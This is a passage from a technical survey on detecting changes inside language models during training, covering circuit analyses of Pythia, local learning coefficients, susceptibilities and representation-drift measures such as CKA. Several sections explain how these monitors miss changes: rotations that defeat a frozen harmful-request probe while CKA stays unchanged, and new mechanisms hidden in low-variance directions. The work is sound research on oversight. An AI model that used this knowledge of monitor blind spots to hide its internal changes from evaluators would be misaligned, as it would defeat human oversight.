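Once a circuit has formed, its parts can change without changing what it computes. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, studied Pythia, a family of open language models with 154 public checkpoints per model, over 300 billion tokens of training. One of their tasks was to continue "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". By the end of training, the model with 160 million parameters did this in three steps:

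1. Induction heads detect that "John" has appeared before.
2. S-inhibition heads use this information to steer later heads away from "John", the subject of the sentence.
3. Name-mover heads attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output, while copy-suppression heads lower the score of the repeated name.

The heads in these roles changed during training, but the model's performance remained stable. Head 6 in layer 4 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at about 30 billion. On a different task, the main successor head, which continues sequences such as "Thursday, Friday", lost its role near the end of training just as a head in layer 11 gained it.

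Tigges and colleagues then tested whether the algorithm had changed too. For each step of the algorithm, they removed the heads with the expected role and divided the effect by the effect of removing every component that could have influenced that step. In models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, this ratio generally stayed above 50 per cent, and above 70 per cent for the final step. It did not shift dramatically when heads exchanged roles.

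An alarm that monitored head 6 in layer 4 would therefore have gone off at 30 billion tokens, even though the model was still solving the task the same way. Monitoring roles instead of particular heads would avoid this false alarm, but it requires first working out the finished circuit, as excluded loss does in grokking. With a ratio only a little above one half, a second mechanism could also grow unnoticed.

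Tigges and colleagues tested the algorithm's stability only on this task, in one family of models. They expect that harder tasks, which allow more varied algorithms, may well behave differently. In another of their tasks, choosing "he" or "she" to match a name, which components made up the circuit changed considerably even late in training, and the researchers did not check whether its algorithm changed too.

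### Different models follow similar schedules

In Pythia models of different sizes, induction heads appeared soon after 2 billion tokens of training, and name movers appeared between 2 and 8 billion. Models with different designs also go through similar changes in behaviour. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) compared the predictions of 1,418 checkpoints with those of n-gram models, which predict a word from counts of short word sequences. A 1-gram model uses only how common each word is, a 2-gram model also uses the previous word, and so on.

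Early in training, the language models' predictions were most like those of 1-gram models. Their resemblance to 2-gram models peaked later, followed in order by 3-, 4- and 5-gram models. This order held for models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, two training datasets and three architectures (transformers, Mamba and RWKV). Word frequency, n-gram probability and similarity in meaning to the surrounding text together explained up to 98 per cent of the variation in the probabilities that the language models gave to words.

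Mamba and RWKV process text without a transformer's attention heads, so a model that shows the familiar sequence of behaviours has not necessarily formed the familiar circuits. The 98 per cent figure describes ordinary words in ordinary sentences, where planning or multi-step reasoning would rarely make much difference, so it leaves more than trivial behaviour unexplained.

Changing the random seed, which sets a model's starting weights and the order of its data, has little effect on the timing of changes during training. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci et al., 2025) compared ten seeds at each of five sizes of Pythia, up to 410 million parameters. Models began to give non-random answers around step 1,000, or about 2 billion tokens, close to when induction heads form. Only two of the fifty runs were abnormal, and both had spikes in their loss. Internal changes also seem to happen at similar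 times across seeds. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* reports that heads attending to the previous token appeared at roughly the same checkpoints in every seed of the smallest Pythia model.

Similar schedules did not produce identical models. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, agreement between seeds on individual test questions fell from about 0.7 at step 1,000 to about 0.5 by step 10,000. Developers can therefore use an earlier run to decide roughly when to save extra checkpoints, but not to predict exactly what the next model will do.

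### Are the transitions real?

The dispute began with changes across model sizes rather than over training time. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied that the suddenness might come from the choice of metric. As the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, accuracy can jump while the probability of the right tokens improves smoothly.

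Steady improvement on each token can look like a sudden ability to solve the whole problem. Suppose an answer has ten tokens, and a model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. It gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰, which is 0.1 per cent when p is 0.5, 11 per cent at 0.8, 35 per cent at 0.9 and 90 per cent at 0.99.

This objection cannot explain every case. The in-context learning score is a difference between two losses and has no pass mark. Chen and colleagues still found their transitions when they used continuous metrics, and when they plotted results against the size of the weights instead of training steps. Barez and colleagues conclude that metrics account for some reported cases but not all, and that it remains an open question which jumps in behaviour reflect real changes of mechanism.

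A change that survives a better metric may still be continuous. In a forum discussion of developmental interpretability, a critic suggested that induction heads produce an S-shaped curve simply because several components have to develop together. A minimal model shows how this can happen. Let a circuit's strength s be the product of two parts, a and b, and let the loss be ½(1 − ab)². Training improves each part at a rate proportional to the other, so progress is slow while both are small. If they start out equal, then in continuous time:

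ds/dt = 2s(1 − s)

A circuit that starts at strength s = 0.0001 takes 3.5 units of time to reach 0.1 and only another 2.2 to reach 0.9. If it starts at one millionth, it takes 5.8 units to reach 0.1, but the rise from there to 0.9 still takes 2.2. The strength grows continuously in both cases, but over a long training run the curve would look like a step.

The critic also complained that people use "phase transition" both for any S-shaped curve and for something much more specific. A researcher from the programme replied by distinguishing two meanings. In a Bayesian transition, an idealised statistical learner moves abruptly from one region of weight space to another once it has seen enough data. In a dynamical transition, the path of ordinary training moves from the influence of one critical point of the loss to that of another. The researcher conceded that nobody had yet established that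 Bayesian transitions occur in networks beyond toy examples, but was reasonably confident that they exist. The local learning coefficient is one way to look for them.

Whether a change looks sudden also depends on how many components or skills a measurement combines. Barez and colleagues describe controlled experiments in which many heads gradually became more like induction heads, and their combined effect produced a sharp jump. Conversely, if a model learns thousands of small skills abruptly but at different times, its overall loss can fall smoothly.

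Widely spaced checkpoints can also make a gradual change look abrupt. After step 1,000, Pythia's checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, or about 2.1 billion tokens. Only one of them, at 4.2 billion tokens, falls within the window from 2.5 to 5 billion in which Olsson and colleagues saw induction heads form, so the heads would seem to appear in a jump almost regardless of how they formed. Chen and colleagues date their transitions by the point where a curve bends upwards most sharply. Even a perfectly smooth S-curve has such a point, so this rule also cannot show that a change was abrupt.

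### Several metrics that break together

An abrupt change in several metrics at once might be more convincing than a change in one, since a single metric can mislead. Hong and Hong (2025) make this argument in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, using a model with 3.6 million parameters trained to write Shakespeare one character at a time. They generated text at many points in training and counted a word as correct if it appeared in the training text.

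Across five seeds, several statistics changed together around steps 230 to 250, while the loss fell smoothly. The average length of correct words grew from about 1.5 to 2.5 characters, and the variety of incorrect words peaked and then collapsed. Hong and Hong conclude that the model reorganised itself internally, and that agreement between independent, continuous metrics rules out an artefact.

The metrics are much less independent than this suggests, because they all come from the same generated text and nearly all depend on the same division into correct and incorrect words. The main one is the index of dispersion, D, which is the variance of a count divided by its mean. Hong and Hong calculated it for the number of correct words in each stretch of 21 words, and again for the number of incorrect words. The two counts always add up to 21, so they have the same variance. If each word is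 correct with probability p, independently of the rest, then:

D for correct words = 1 − p
D for incorrect words = p

As p rises, D falls from 1 towards 0 for correct words and rises from 0 towards 1 for incorrect ones. Hong and Hong treat a swap like this as a signature of the transition, but a steady increase in the share of correct words would also produce it.

This calculation does not explain the brief, sharp turns in Hong and Hong's curves, but their method of generating text might. By default, the model always output the most likely next character, so a tiny change in probabilities could change that character and all the text after it. The same kind of threshold makes accuracy misleading. Hong and Hong measured nothing inside the network, and they acknowledge that how their statistics relate to its internal representations is still an open question. Their results show that a small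 model's writing can improve quickly while its loss falls smoothly, but are weak evidence of an internal transition.

*Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside—Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models* (Parley, 2026) connects steps in the loss more strongly to changes inside the network. Parley trained small transformers to predict the last symbol of sentences from an artificial grammar, in which hidden symbols branch into smaller ones like the phrases of a sentence. Because the grammar's statistics are known, Parley could calculate the lowest possible loss for a model that uses only the last few symbols, and how much lower the loss can go with each further level of hidden structure.

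The loss levelled off at stages that matched these calculations. At each successive stage, Parley's probes detected information about further levels of the hidden tree. Early on, the network relied on neighbouring symbols and used mainly its first layers. Later, its middle layers represented the most abstract structure, and the layers after them refined the prediction. Because the losses matched the calculated ones, the network probably used this information. The same method would be hard to apply to ordinary text, because nobody has a complete grammar of it from which to calculate the stages.

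## Can a shift be found without knowing what to look for?

To detect an unfamiliar change, an evaluator needs a quantity that she can compute for any checkpoint and that changes when the model's computation does. Measures like excluded loss are unsuitable because they depend on knowing the finished circuit. The leading candidate is the local learning coefficient (LLC), from Watanabe's singular learning theory.

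### The volume of nearly equal weights

Suppose training has brought a network to weights w* at a minimum of the loss. Some of the surrounding weights do almost as well. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weights whose loss is within a tolerance ε of the minimum. As ε shrinks, this volume shrinks too, and the LLC, written λ, is the exponent that sets the rate:

V(ε) ≈ c × ε^λ × (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

Here c is a constant and m is a whole number called the multiplicity. In the examples below m is 1, so the logarithm drops out.

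A network with a single weight shows how the exponent works. If the loss is w², the weights within tolerance run from −√ε to √ε, a range of length 2ε^(1/2), so the LLC is 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, the length is 2ε^(1/4) and the LLC is 1/4. Tightening the tolerance 10,000-fold shrinks the first range 100-fold but the second only 10-fold. A weight with no effect on the loss contributes 0 because its range does not shrink.

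When the loss is a sum of such terms, each in a different weight, their contributions to the LLC add up, so a model whose loss behaves like w² in each of its d weights has an LLC of d/2. Neural networks have lower values because many changes to their weights leave the outputs the same. The LLC is therefore something like half the number of directions in which the data constrain the weights. It does not measure how steeply the loss rises in those directions, so a loss of 100w² also has an LLC of 1/2.

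Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, explain why the LLC might reveal a change that doesn't show in the loss. A network can reach the same loss by memorising its data, which uses a large fraction of its weights, or by finding a general solution, which uses fewer. In the maze example, switching from a stored table to search should lower the LLC even though the score stays the same. But two algorithms that constrain the weights equally would have the same LLC.

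### Estimating the LLC by disturbing the weights

Nobody can compute these volumes directly for a network with millions of weights. The usual estimator, due to Edmund Lau and colleagues, disturbs the weights at random and measures how much the loss rises:

estimated λ = nβ × (average loss of the disturbed weights − loss at w*)

In this formula n is the number of training examples and β, the inverse temperature, sets how strongly the sampler avoids high loss. The sampler draws weights w with probability proportional to exp(−nβL(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²), where L is the loss and γ keeps the draws close to the checkpoint. The standard procedure is called stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics, or SGLD:

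1. Start at the checkpoint's weights, w*.
2. Take a small step that lowers the loss on a random batch of data, combined with a slight pull back towards w*.
3. Add random noise to every weight and record the loss.
4. Repeat for hundreds or thousands of steps, usually in several independent chains, and put the average loss into the formula.

With step size η, each update is:

new w = w − (η/2) × [nβ∇L(w) + γ(w − w*)] + noise of variance η

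In the one-weight examples, the formula gives the right answer if the sampler works perfectly and the pull is negligible. For a loss of w², the draws follow a bell curve with variance 1/(2nβ). Their average loss is also 1/(2nβ), and multiplying by nβ gives 1/2. For a loss of w⁴, the average loss is 1/(4nβ), and multiplying by nβ gives 1/4.

### Why a Bayesian learner switches abruptly

A Bayesian learner does not settle on one set of weights. It gives every possible set a probability that depends on how well it fits the examples so far. Watanabe showed that, with n examples, the total probability of a region of weight space depends mainly on a quantity called the free energy:

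free energy ≈ n × loss + λ × log n

The region with the lowest free energy gets nearly all the probability. Suppose a simple solution has a loss 0.05 higher than a complex one, but an LLC 45 lower. The simple solution's worse fit then adds 0.05n to its free energy, while the complex solution's greater complexity adds 45 log n to its own.

| Examples | Penalty for worse fit | Penalty for complexity | Favoured solution |
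|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50 | 311 | simple |
| 8,100 | 405 | 405 | neither |
| 20,000 | 1,000 | 446 | complex |

Above about 8,100 examples, the complex solution is more probable than the simple one. The switch is fast because probability falls exponentially as free energy rises. If we ignore the smaller terms in Watanabe's formula, the probability of the complex solution rises from 1 per cent to 99 per cent over about 200 examples.

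Gradient descent may not behave this way, because it follows a single path through weight space. It can get stuck near a worse solution, or reach a better one early because the slope happens to lead there. A training step is also not the same as a new example. In grokking, the training set never grows, so n stays constant. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes it as a central open question whether the theory predicts which solutions gradient descent selects. *Patterning* (2026), which uses the theory to steer training, assumes that gradient descent finds the solutions a Bayesian learner would favour.

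There is some evidence of a link. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang et al., 2024) cites an experiment on small autoencoders, networks that learn to reproduce their input. Under both kinds of learning, the autoencoders switched rapidly between ways of encoding the data, and the estimated LLC changed suddenly at each switch.

### Stages in two small transformers

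Hoogland and colleagues used the theory as an analogy, and reasoned that a qualitative change in a network should appear as a rise or fall in the LLC, with a brief plateau before and after. They estimated the LLC at checkpoints throughout training, smoothed the curve, and marked a stage boundary wherever it levelled off. Then they looked for what had changed in each stage.

Their language model had two layers of attention heads, no MLPs and about 3 million parameters. The table combines their findings with the sizes of the changes, which come from an earlier version of the work, *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024).

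| Stage | Training steps | Change in loss | Change in LLC | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | which token usually follows the current one |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | common sequences of three or four tokens; use of position |
| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | −0.18 | −1.57 | previous-token heads begin to form |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | −0.40 | +8.62 | induction heads, and with them learning from context |
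| LM5 | 17,000–50,000 | −0.34 | +1.77 | no significant change found |

Some changes began or ended at a stage boundary. This is better evidence than a change falling within a stage, which any change would do because the stages cover the whole run. The model's predictions were closest to simple two-token statistics around the end of LM1, and removing its information about position made almost no difference until then. All five runs with different random seeds went through LM1 to LM4, though LM5 split into further stages in three of them.

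The method also missed that, during LM2, the heads that would later form the induction circuit had begun to read from and write to a shared part of the residual stream before any measurable change in the model's outputs or attention patterns. The LLC was rising at the time, so no plateau marked this change. Hoogland and colleagues found it with a score designed to show which heads pass information to each other.

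The second model had about 50,000 parameters. Each of its prompts contained several pairs (x, y) generated by an unknown linear rule, and the model had to predict y for a new x. In the first 1,000 steps, it learned to ignore the examples and predict roughly zero, which is the best prediction without using them. By step 40,000, it had learned to infer the rule from the examples. From then until step 320,000, its LLC fell. During this period, the model kept improving on typical inputs but became worse at inferring the rule when the inputs were unusually large. Many weights in its final normalisation layer also shrank to zero.

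This late period is the most relevant to safety, because a test on typical inputs would have shown only improvement. It is also the hardest to explain with the free energy. In the transition above, a lower loss makes up for a higher LLC. A fall in the LLC would also reduce the free energy, but Hoogland and colleagues say a full theoretical account of these stages is still missing.

"Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers" also tested measures of curvature, which missed three of the four stage boundaries in the regression model. This supports using the local learning coefficient (LLC) instead of a simpler measure, at least for that model. Despite the word "drives" in its title, the paper leaves it to future work to establish that changes in the loss geometry cause changes in the network.

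### Which heads change, and on which data

A single number for the whole model cannot show where a change happened. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2024) makes the LLC more specific in two ways. The weight-refined LLC disturbs one component, such as an attention head, while holding the rest of the network fixed. The data-refined LLC measures the damage on a chosen kind of text.

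They applied both to the same 3-million-parameter language model. The weight-refined curves of the heads started similar and then diverged. When a standard algorithm grouped the curves by shape, the groups matched the types of head the researchers had identified from behaviour: previous-token heads, current-token heads, induction heads, and heads that memorise common token sequences, called multigrams. In the second layer, heads with higher values tended to have memorised more multigrams, while heads with lower values followed simple rules such as induction.

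The model's two induction heads had almost identical weight-refined LLCs at the end of training, but when Wang and colleagues measured the LLCs on computer code, one head's was clearly higher. They predicted that this head specialised in patterns common in code. The predictions that worsened most when they removed it did involve more punctuation and special characters than those that worsened most when they removed the other head.

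Susceptibilities go further and give a score for each head on each token. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, borrowed the idea from physics, where a material's susceptibility describes how it responds to a weak external field. Here the field is a slight change in the training data, such as mixing in a small share h of code:

new data = (1 − h) × original data + h × code

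The susceptibility of a head is the rate at which the expected loss associated with its weights changes as h moves away from zero. Retraining is unnecessary, because the same quantity is a covariance that SGLD can estimate at a single checkpoint. For a particular token in context:

susceptibility = −covariance(rise in overall loss from disturbing the head, loss on this token − overall loss)

A negative value means that disturbances to the head that worsen the model's overall performance also tend to make this token less likely, so the head probably helps predict it. A positive value suggests that the head normally lowers the token's probability.

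Baker and colleagues put the scores in a table with a row for each token and a column for each head, and looked for the main patterns of variation. The first pattern accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in one layer and 99 per cent in the other, and mostly reflected how strongly the heads responded as a group. The differences between induction heads and multigram heads were in the remaining variation, so this method depends on reliable estimates of small effects.

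Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Embryology of a Language Model*, tracked these scores through training. They described each token in context by its susceptibilities across all 16 heads, then mapped the tokens so that those with similar scores lay close together. At step 900, different kinds of token were mostly mixed together. As the induction circuit formed, tokens that completed a repeated pattern moved apart from the rest. A group of spaces and line breaks also split off. This led the researchers to a mechanism for counting such characters, which earlier studies of the model had missed. Such maps distort large distances, but three other training runs produced similar ones.

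This is the closest any of these methods has come to finding a change nobody was looking for. Later work has applied susceptibilities to somewhat larger models. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) found 510 interpretable clusters of tokens in a Pythia model with 14 million parameters. About half matched features from a sparse autoencoder, a separate method for extracting interpretable directions from activations. The clusters stayed coherent when the researchers measured them with models of up to 1.4 billion parameters.

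*Patterning* tested whether the scores reflect anything that matters to training. Reweighting the training data along the second main pattern in the table of susceptibilities made the induction circuit form earlier or later. The researchers also used differences in the LLC to choose which of two algorithms a network learned on an artificial task of checking whether brackets balance. These experiments show that the measurements give some control over what forms in a network, which correlations between curves could not show.

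### Dividing training into hidden states

In *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2023) took a more empirical approach that does not rely on singular learning theory. They calculated 14 simple statistics of the weights at each checkpoint, such as their overall size and variance, and fitted a hidden Markov model to the results. A hidden Markov model assumes that a system moves between a few unobserved states, each with its own typical measurements, and that the probability of the next state depends only on the current one.

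They trained 40 networks on each task with different random seeds, standardised the statistics, and chose the number of states with a criterion that penalises complexity. The fitted model mapped the routes that networks took through training. For addition modulo 113, the grokking task that Nanda and colleagues had analysed, every run began in one state and reached low loss in another. The fastest runs went directly between them as the size of the weights fell by 1.68 standard deviations. Slower runs passed through extra states after the size of the weights fell too little (0.59) or too much (2.08).

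Hu and colleagues called these optional, slower states detours. The share of time a run spent in each state explained 98 per cent of the variation in how long it took to generalise. These shares are calculated over the whole run, and a network that converges late necessarily spends more of its time in the earlier states, so the figure is less impressive than it sounds. Hu and colleagues say that they are not forecasting convergence.

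Detours also depended on how the networks were set up. Adding layer normalisation and using smaller batches made the addition network converge about 30 times faster and removed its detours. Taking stabilising components out of an image classifier introduced detours.

A hidden Markov model will always divide training into states, even when nothing abrupt has happened. The unmodified image classifier learned smoothly, and its states mostly marked successive increases in the size and spread of its weights. In the addition task, the starting state included all of memorisation. The states are based on 14 statistics of the weights, so the method would miss a change in computation that didn't affect those statistics. It also needs many training runs, which Hu and colleagues acknowledge may be infeasible for very large models.

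### How reliable are the measurements?

LLC estimates depend on the sampler's settings, and Hoogland and colleagues describe three ways the sampler can fail. If the loss gradient has too much influence, the estimates can explode. If the steps are too small, the chains do not explore enough to converge. If the pull towards the checkpoint is too weak, the chains escape to a better solution. Settings that work at the end of training can fail earlier, so researchers have to test them at several checkpoints. Dividing training into stages requires further choices, including how much to smooth the curve and how flat it must be to count as a plateau.

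The theory also defines the LLC only at a minimum of the loss, and a mid-training checkpoint is usually not at one. Hoogland and colleagues still got stable estimates when the pull towards the checkpoint was strong enough, but they consider the reason an open problem.

In *From Global to Local*, Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) point out that existing proofs that SGLD converges rely on assumptions that probably do not hold for neural networks. They therefore tested five samplers on deep linear networks, which only multiply their input by a series of matrices and whose exact LLCs are known. Sampling recovered useful information about the true values in networks of up to about 100 million parameters. The best sampler was a version of SGLD that adjusts the step size separately for each weight.

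For transformers, there are no known correct values to check the estimates against. Wang and colleagues, in their work on refined LLCs, trust the ordering of their estimates but not the exact values. Urdshals and colleagues tested LLC estimates independently by compressing Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters. A model with a lower LLC has fewer constrained directions in its weights, so it should tolerate more compression. Models with higher estimated LLCs were harder to compress, and when compression meant storing each weight with fewer bits, the relationship was close to linear over much of training. This suggests that the estimates track overall complexity in large models, but not that they pick out particular mechanisms.

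Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) tested this most directly in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*. They first used interventions to find the circuit that Pythia-1B uses to choose the right closing bracket in strings such as "( [ ] )". The circuit involved 26 of the model's 144 heads and MLPs. They then measured the loss geometry around every component at all 154 checkpoints to see whether that geometry changed when the component's importance to the task changed.

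With its usual settings, SGLD moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions. Keeping the weights close enough to their original values to preserve the predictions left the estimate with almost no information. Ji and colleagues therefore used small disturbances whose effect on the predictions they had checked, and calculated the curvature directly.

Changes in a component's total curvature had a median correlation of 0.51 with changes in the effect of removing it. But replacing the component's own removal effect with the typical effect across the whole model only lowered the correlation to 0.50, so most of the agreement came from a trend that the components shared.

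Ji and colleagues also calculated a quantity closer to the LLC, which counts the constrained directions in each component. It was more specific to the component, but it worked poorly for components inside the circuit, where it mattered most. Changes in the quantity had a correlation of only 0.09 with changes in importance for those components, compared with 0.47 for components outside the circuit. They explain that circuit components mainly grew stronger along directions that the data already constrained. The LLC is insensitive to such growth by design, which is why w² and 100w² both have an LLC of 1/2.

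This result comes from one model on one artificial task. On brackets in natural text, where Ji and colleagues had not identified the circuit, the agreement between geometry and importance at the final checkpoint fell from 0.64 to 0.16. The result still counts against using the LLC alone to monitor a mechanism that is already present but becoming more influential. Planning could well grow in this way.

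The computation required also limits these methods. Estimating the LLC across the checkpoints of the 3-million-parameter model took about 200 hours on an A100 graphics processor, although later runs with fewer chains took about two hours on Google's specialised chips. Hoogland and colleagues found that the computation grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. According to Ji and colleagues, researchers had applied these methods by late 2026 to a reward model with 9 billion parameters, which is still small compared with the largest language models.

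### Interpreting a detected stage

Hoogland and colleagues expect only large-scale changes, such as the arrival of learning from context, to produce separate plateaus in a whole model's LLC, so a smaller mechanism might develop without one. Researchers can detect more with refined LLCs and susceptibilities, but they have to choose which components and data to measure, and those choices depend partly on what they expect to find.

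A stage can be clearly detectable even when it is unclear what changed in the network. In LM3, the language model's LLC fell while its loss improved, which suggested that the network had become simpler in some way. Hoogland and colleagues could only guess that this had to do with interactions between heads. Wang and colleagues later used refined LLCs, computed on text generated by a one-layer transformer, to measure how much information each head still held about simple multigrams. From around LM3, this information declined relative to everything else the heads had learned, and further tests suggested that heads in the two layers had begun to work together on more complex multigrams.

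That partial explanation required a second study, which used specially generated data and knowledge of what one-layer transformers can do, even though the model had only 16 attention heads. Researchers also did this work after training had finished, when they could see the whole LLC curve.

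## What do measures of representation drift detect, and what do they miss?

Comparing activations takes much less compute than estimating the LLC. An evaluator runs two checkpoints on the same inputs, records the activations of one layer in each, and calculates how much the activations differ.

### Comparing two sets of activations

Suppose a layer has p neurons and the fixed input set contains n inputs. Each checkpoint then produces a table of activations with n rows and p columns, X for the earlier checkpoint and Y for the later one. The simplest comparison subtracts one table from the other:

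direct drift = ‖Y − X‖ / ‖X‖

Here ‖X‖ is the square root of the sum of X's squared entries. Subtraction makes sense for two checkpoints of one training run because their neurons correspond. In networks trained separately, the tenth neuron of one has no particular connection to the tenth neuron of the other, so researchers need measures that ignore how neurons are arranged. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) surveys more than 50 measures and lists the transformations that each one ignores, known as its invariances. For the three best-known families of measures, researchers usually begin by subtracting each column's mean.

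Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares the relationships between inputs. For each checkpoint, it builds an n × n table showing how similar the activations are for every pair of inputs, then measures how well the two tables agree. The linear version simplifies to:

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

A centered kernel alignment (CKA) value of 1 means perfect agreement. Rotating all the activations, reflecting them, or multiplying them all by the same number does not change CKA.

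Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) looks for a weighted sum of the columns of X and a weighted sum of the columns of Y that correlate as strongly as possible. It then looks for further pairs, each uncorrelated with those already found, and averages the correlations:

mean CCA = (ρ₁ + ρ₂ + … + ρₚ) / p

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) is unaffected by any invertible linear transformation, including one that stretches some directions and shrinks others. If the layer has more neurons than there are inputs, almost any two tables of activations count as equivalent, so the result is meaningless. A common variant, projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA), gives more weight to the correlations that account for more of the original activations.

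Orthogonal Procrustes distance rotates or reflects X to match Y as closely as possible and measures the difference that remains:

distance² = smallest ‖XQ − Y‖² over all rotations and reflections Q
= ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2 × (sum of the singular values of XᵀY)

The singular values of a matrix are the factors by which it stretches space along perpendicular directions. Rotation and reflection don't affect Procrustes distance, but scale does unless the researcher first divides each table by its overall size.

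### A rotation that breaks a probe

A two-neuron layer shows why these invariances matter. Suppose a linear probe separates harmful from harmless requests. The class averages lie three standard deviations apart, and the noise is the same in every direction. The best probe projects activations onto the line through the averages, and its AUC is Φ(3/√2) ≈ 0.98, where Φ(z) is the area under the standard normal curve below z.

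Further training then rotates all the activations by an angle θ, and the next layer adjusts to undo the rotation. Along the direction that the frozen probe reads, the distance between the classes shrinks to 3 cos θ, so:

AUC of the frozen probe = Φ(3 cos θ / √2)

| Rotation | CKA | Procrustes distance | Direct drift | AUC, frozen probe | AUC, refitted probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 0 | 0% | 0.98 | 0.98 |
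| 30° | 1 | 0 | 52% | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| 60° | 1 | 0 | 100% | 0.86 | 0.98 |
| 90° | 1 | 0 | 141% | 0.50 | 0.98 |

Mean CCA also stays at 1. At 90° the monitor performs at chance, although none of the three invariant measures changes. An evaluator who relied on CKA to decide when to rebuild the probe would never rebuild it. Direct drift detects the rotation, but it would mislead anyone looking for an internal shift.

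The information survives, so a simple correction can restore the probe. Real drift can be just as simple to correct. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports that a linear map plus a constant shift, fitted to paired activations without labels, restored drifted probes in all nine cases.

### Large drift with the same outputs

In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) analysed how hidden activations can change while outputs stay the same in two-layer linear networks, whose output is W₂W₁x. For any invertible matrix Q, changing W₁ to QW₁ and W₂ to W₂Q⁻¹ leaves every output the same. When they moved networks at random among equivalent solutions, a linear decoder fitted at the start quickly became inaccurate. They also trained a nonlinear network to recognise handwritten digits, then altered its weights until a plot of its hidden activations looked like two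 elephants. The altered network still predicted the same class for every training image.

Representations probably do not drift this freely during ordinary training. Braun and colleagues proved that, among the linear networks that solve a task, those with the smallest weights all have the same hidden activations up to rotation and reflection. If weight decay pushes real networks towards such solutions, much of the drift that remains could be rotation, which breaks frozen probes but does not change CKA or Procrustes distance.

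*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) proves that representational similarity guarantees functional similarity. But the proof is about what a decoder could extract from the activations, so the network's later layers can still start using the same activations differently.

Measurements on a large language model show why the direction of drift matters. Wu (2026), in *Representation Drift in Continual Learning*, trained a 48-layer model on seven tasks in sequence and measured direct drift on general mathematics and code. When Wu updated only a built-in memory table, the activations on mathematics drifted by 26 per cent, but the loss on it changed by just −0.01. The output layer stayed frozen, so the gap between the scores of two candidate tokens changed by exactly:

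change in gap = (u₁ − u₂) · (h′ − h)

Here u₁ and u₂ are the two tokens' output weights, and h and h′ are the final activations before and after training. Drift at right angles to u₁ − u₂ does not change the gap. Similarly, the score of a frozen probe with weights w changes by w · (h′ − h), so an evaluator can measure the part of the drift that affects a particular monitor.

The changes that drift measures detect also depend on the choice of inputs. In Wu's experiments, how much the model forgot about a task correlated with drift on that task's inputs (rank correlation 0.85), but not with drift on general text. Measuring drift on a fixed set of inputs could similarly miss a new planning mechanism if none of those inputs activate it.

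Small changes between neighbouring checkpoints can add up or cancel out. With the memory table, drift from the original model reached 25 per cent after the first task and then stayed about level, because later changes partly reversed earlier ones. When Wu trained adapters (small added weight matrices) instead, drift kept growing. Evaluators should therefore compare each new checkpoint with the one they built their monitor on, not only with the previous one.

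### Which changes do the measures miss?

A useful measure should rise when a change affects what a network can do and stay low otherwise. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, 2021) tested CKA, PWCCA and Procrustes distance against both criteria, mainly on versions of the language model BERT.

One test for false alarms compared BERT models that differed only in their random seed. Under PWCCA, layer 7 of one model was further from layer 7 of the other than from any other layer of its own model, so differences between seeds obscured the large differences between layers. CKA separated the layers better than PWCCA did, and Procrustes distance fell between the two.

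To test for missed changes, Ding and colleagues deleted a layer's principal components, the perpendicular directions along which its activations vary, starting with the smallest. They counted a change as detectable once the measured distance exceeded the typical distance between two seeds. In BERT's last layer, PWCCA crossed this threshold after they had deleted about 55 per cent of the components, when a sentiment probe's accuracy had fallen from 80 to 75 per cent. Procrustes distance crossed it after 85 per cent, with accuracy at 70 per cent, and CKA after 97 per cent, with accuracy at 63 per cent, where guessing would score 50. They concluded that CKA failed to detect changes outside the top ten components.

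These thresholds apply only to comparisons between separately trained models. Two checkpoints from one run usually differ much less than two models trained from different seeds, so a baseline from ordinary continued training could reveal smaller changes.

CKA misses small components because it depends on the fourth power of their size. Suppose a layer's activations have a spread of 10 along one direction and 1 along each of 20 others. Deleting the 20 smaller directions removes 17 per cent of the variance, but:

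CKA = 10⁴ / (√(10⁴ + 20) × √10⁴) = 0.999

Klabunde and colleagues note that in language models, a few dimensions often have much higher variance than the rest. This makes some reassuring results hard to interpret. In *PRISM*, Runwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) found that CKA between models before and after reinforcement learning stayed above 0.998, even though this training raised scores on a hard science test by 17 to 28 points in some models. They conclude that reinforcement learning preserved the geometry of the representations. That may be true of the high-variance directions, but CKA could stay just as high if training added a new mechanism in a low-variance one.

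Ding and colleagues also calculated how well each measure's ranking of differences between representations matched the ranking of differences in performance. In this table, 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship:

| What varied | Performance measured | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
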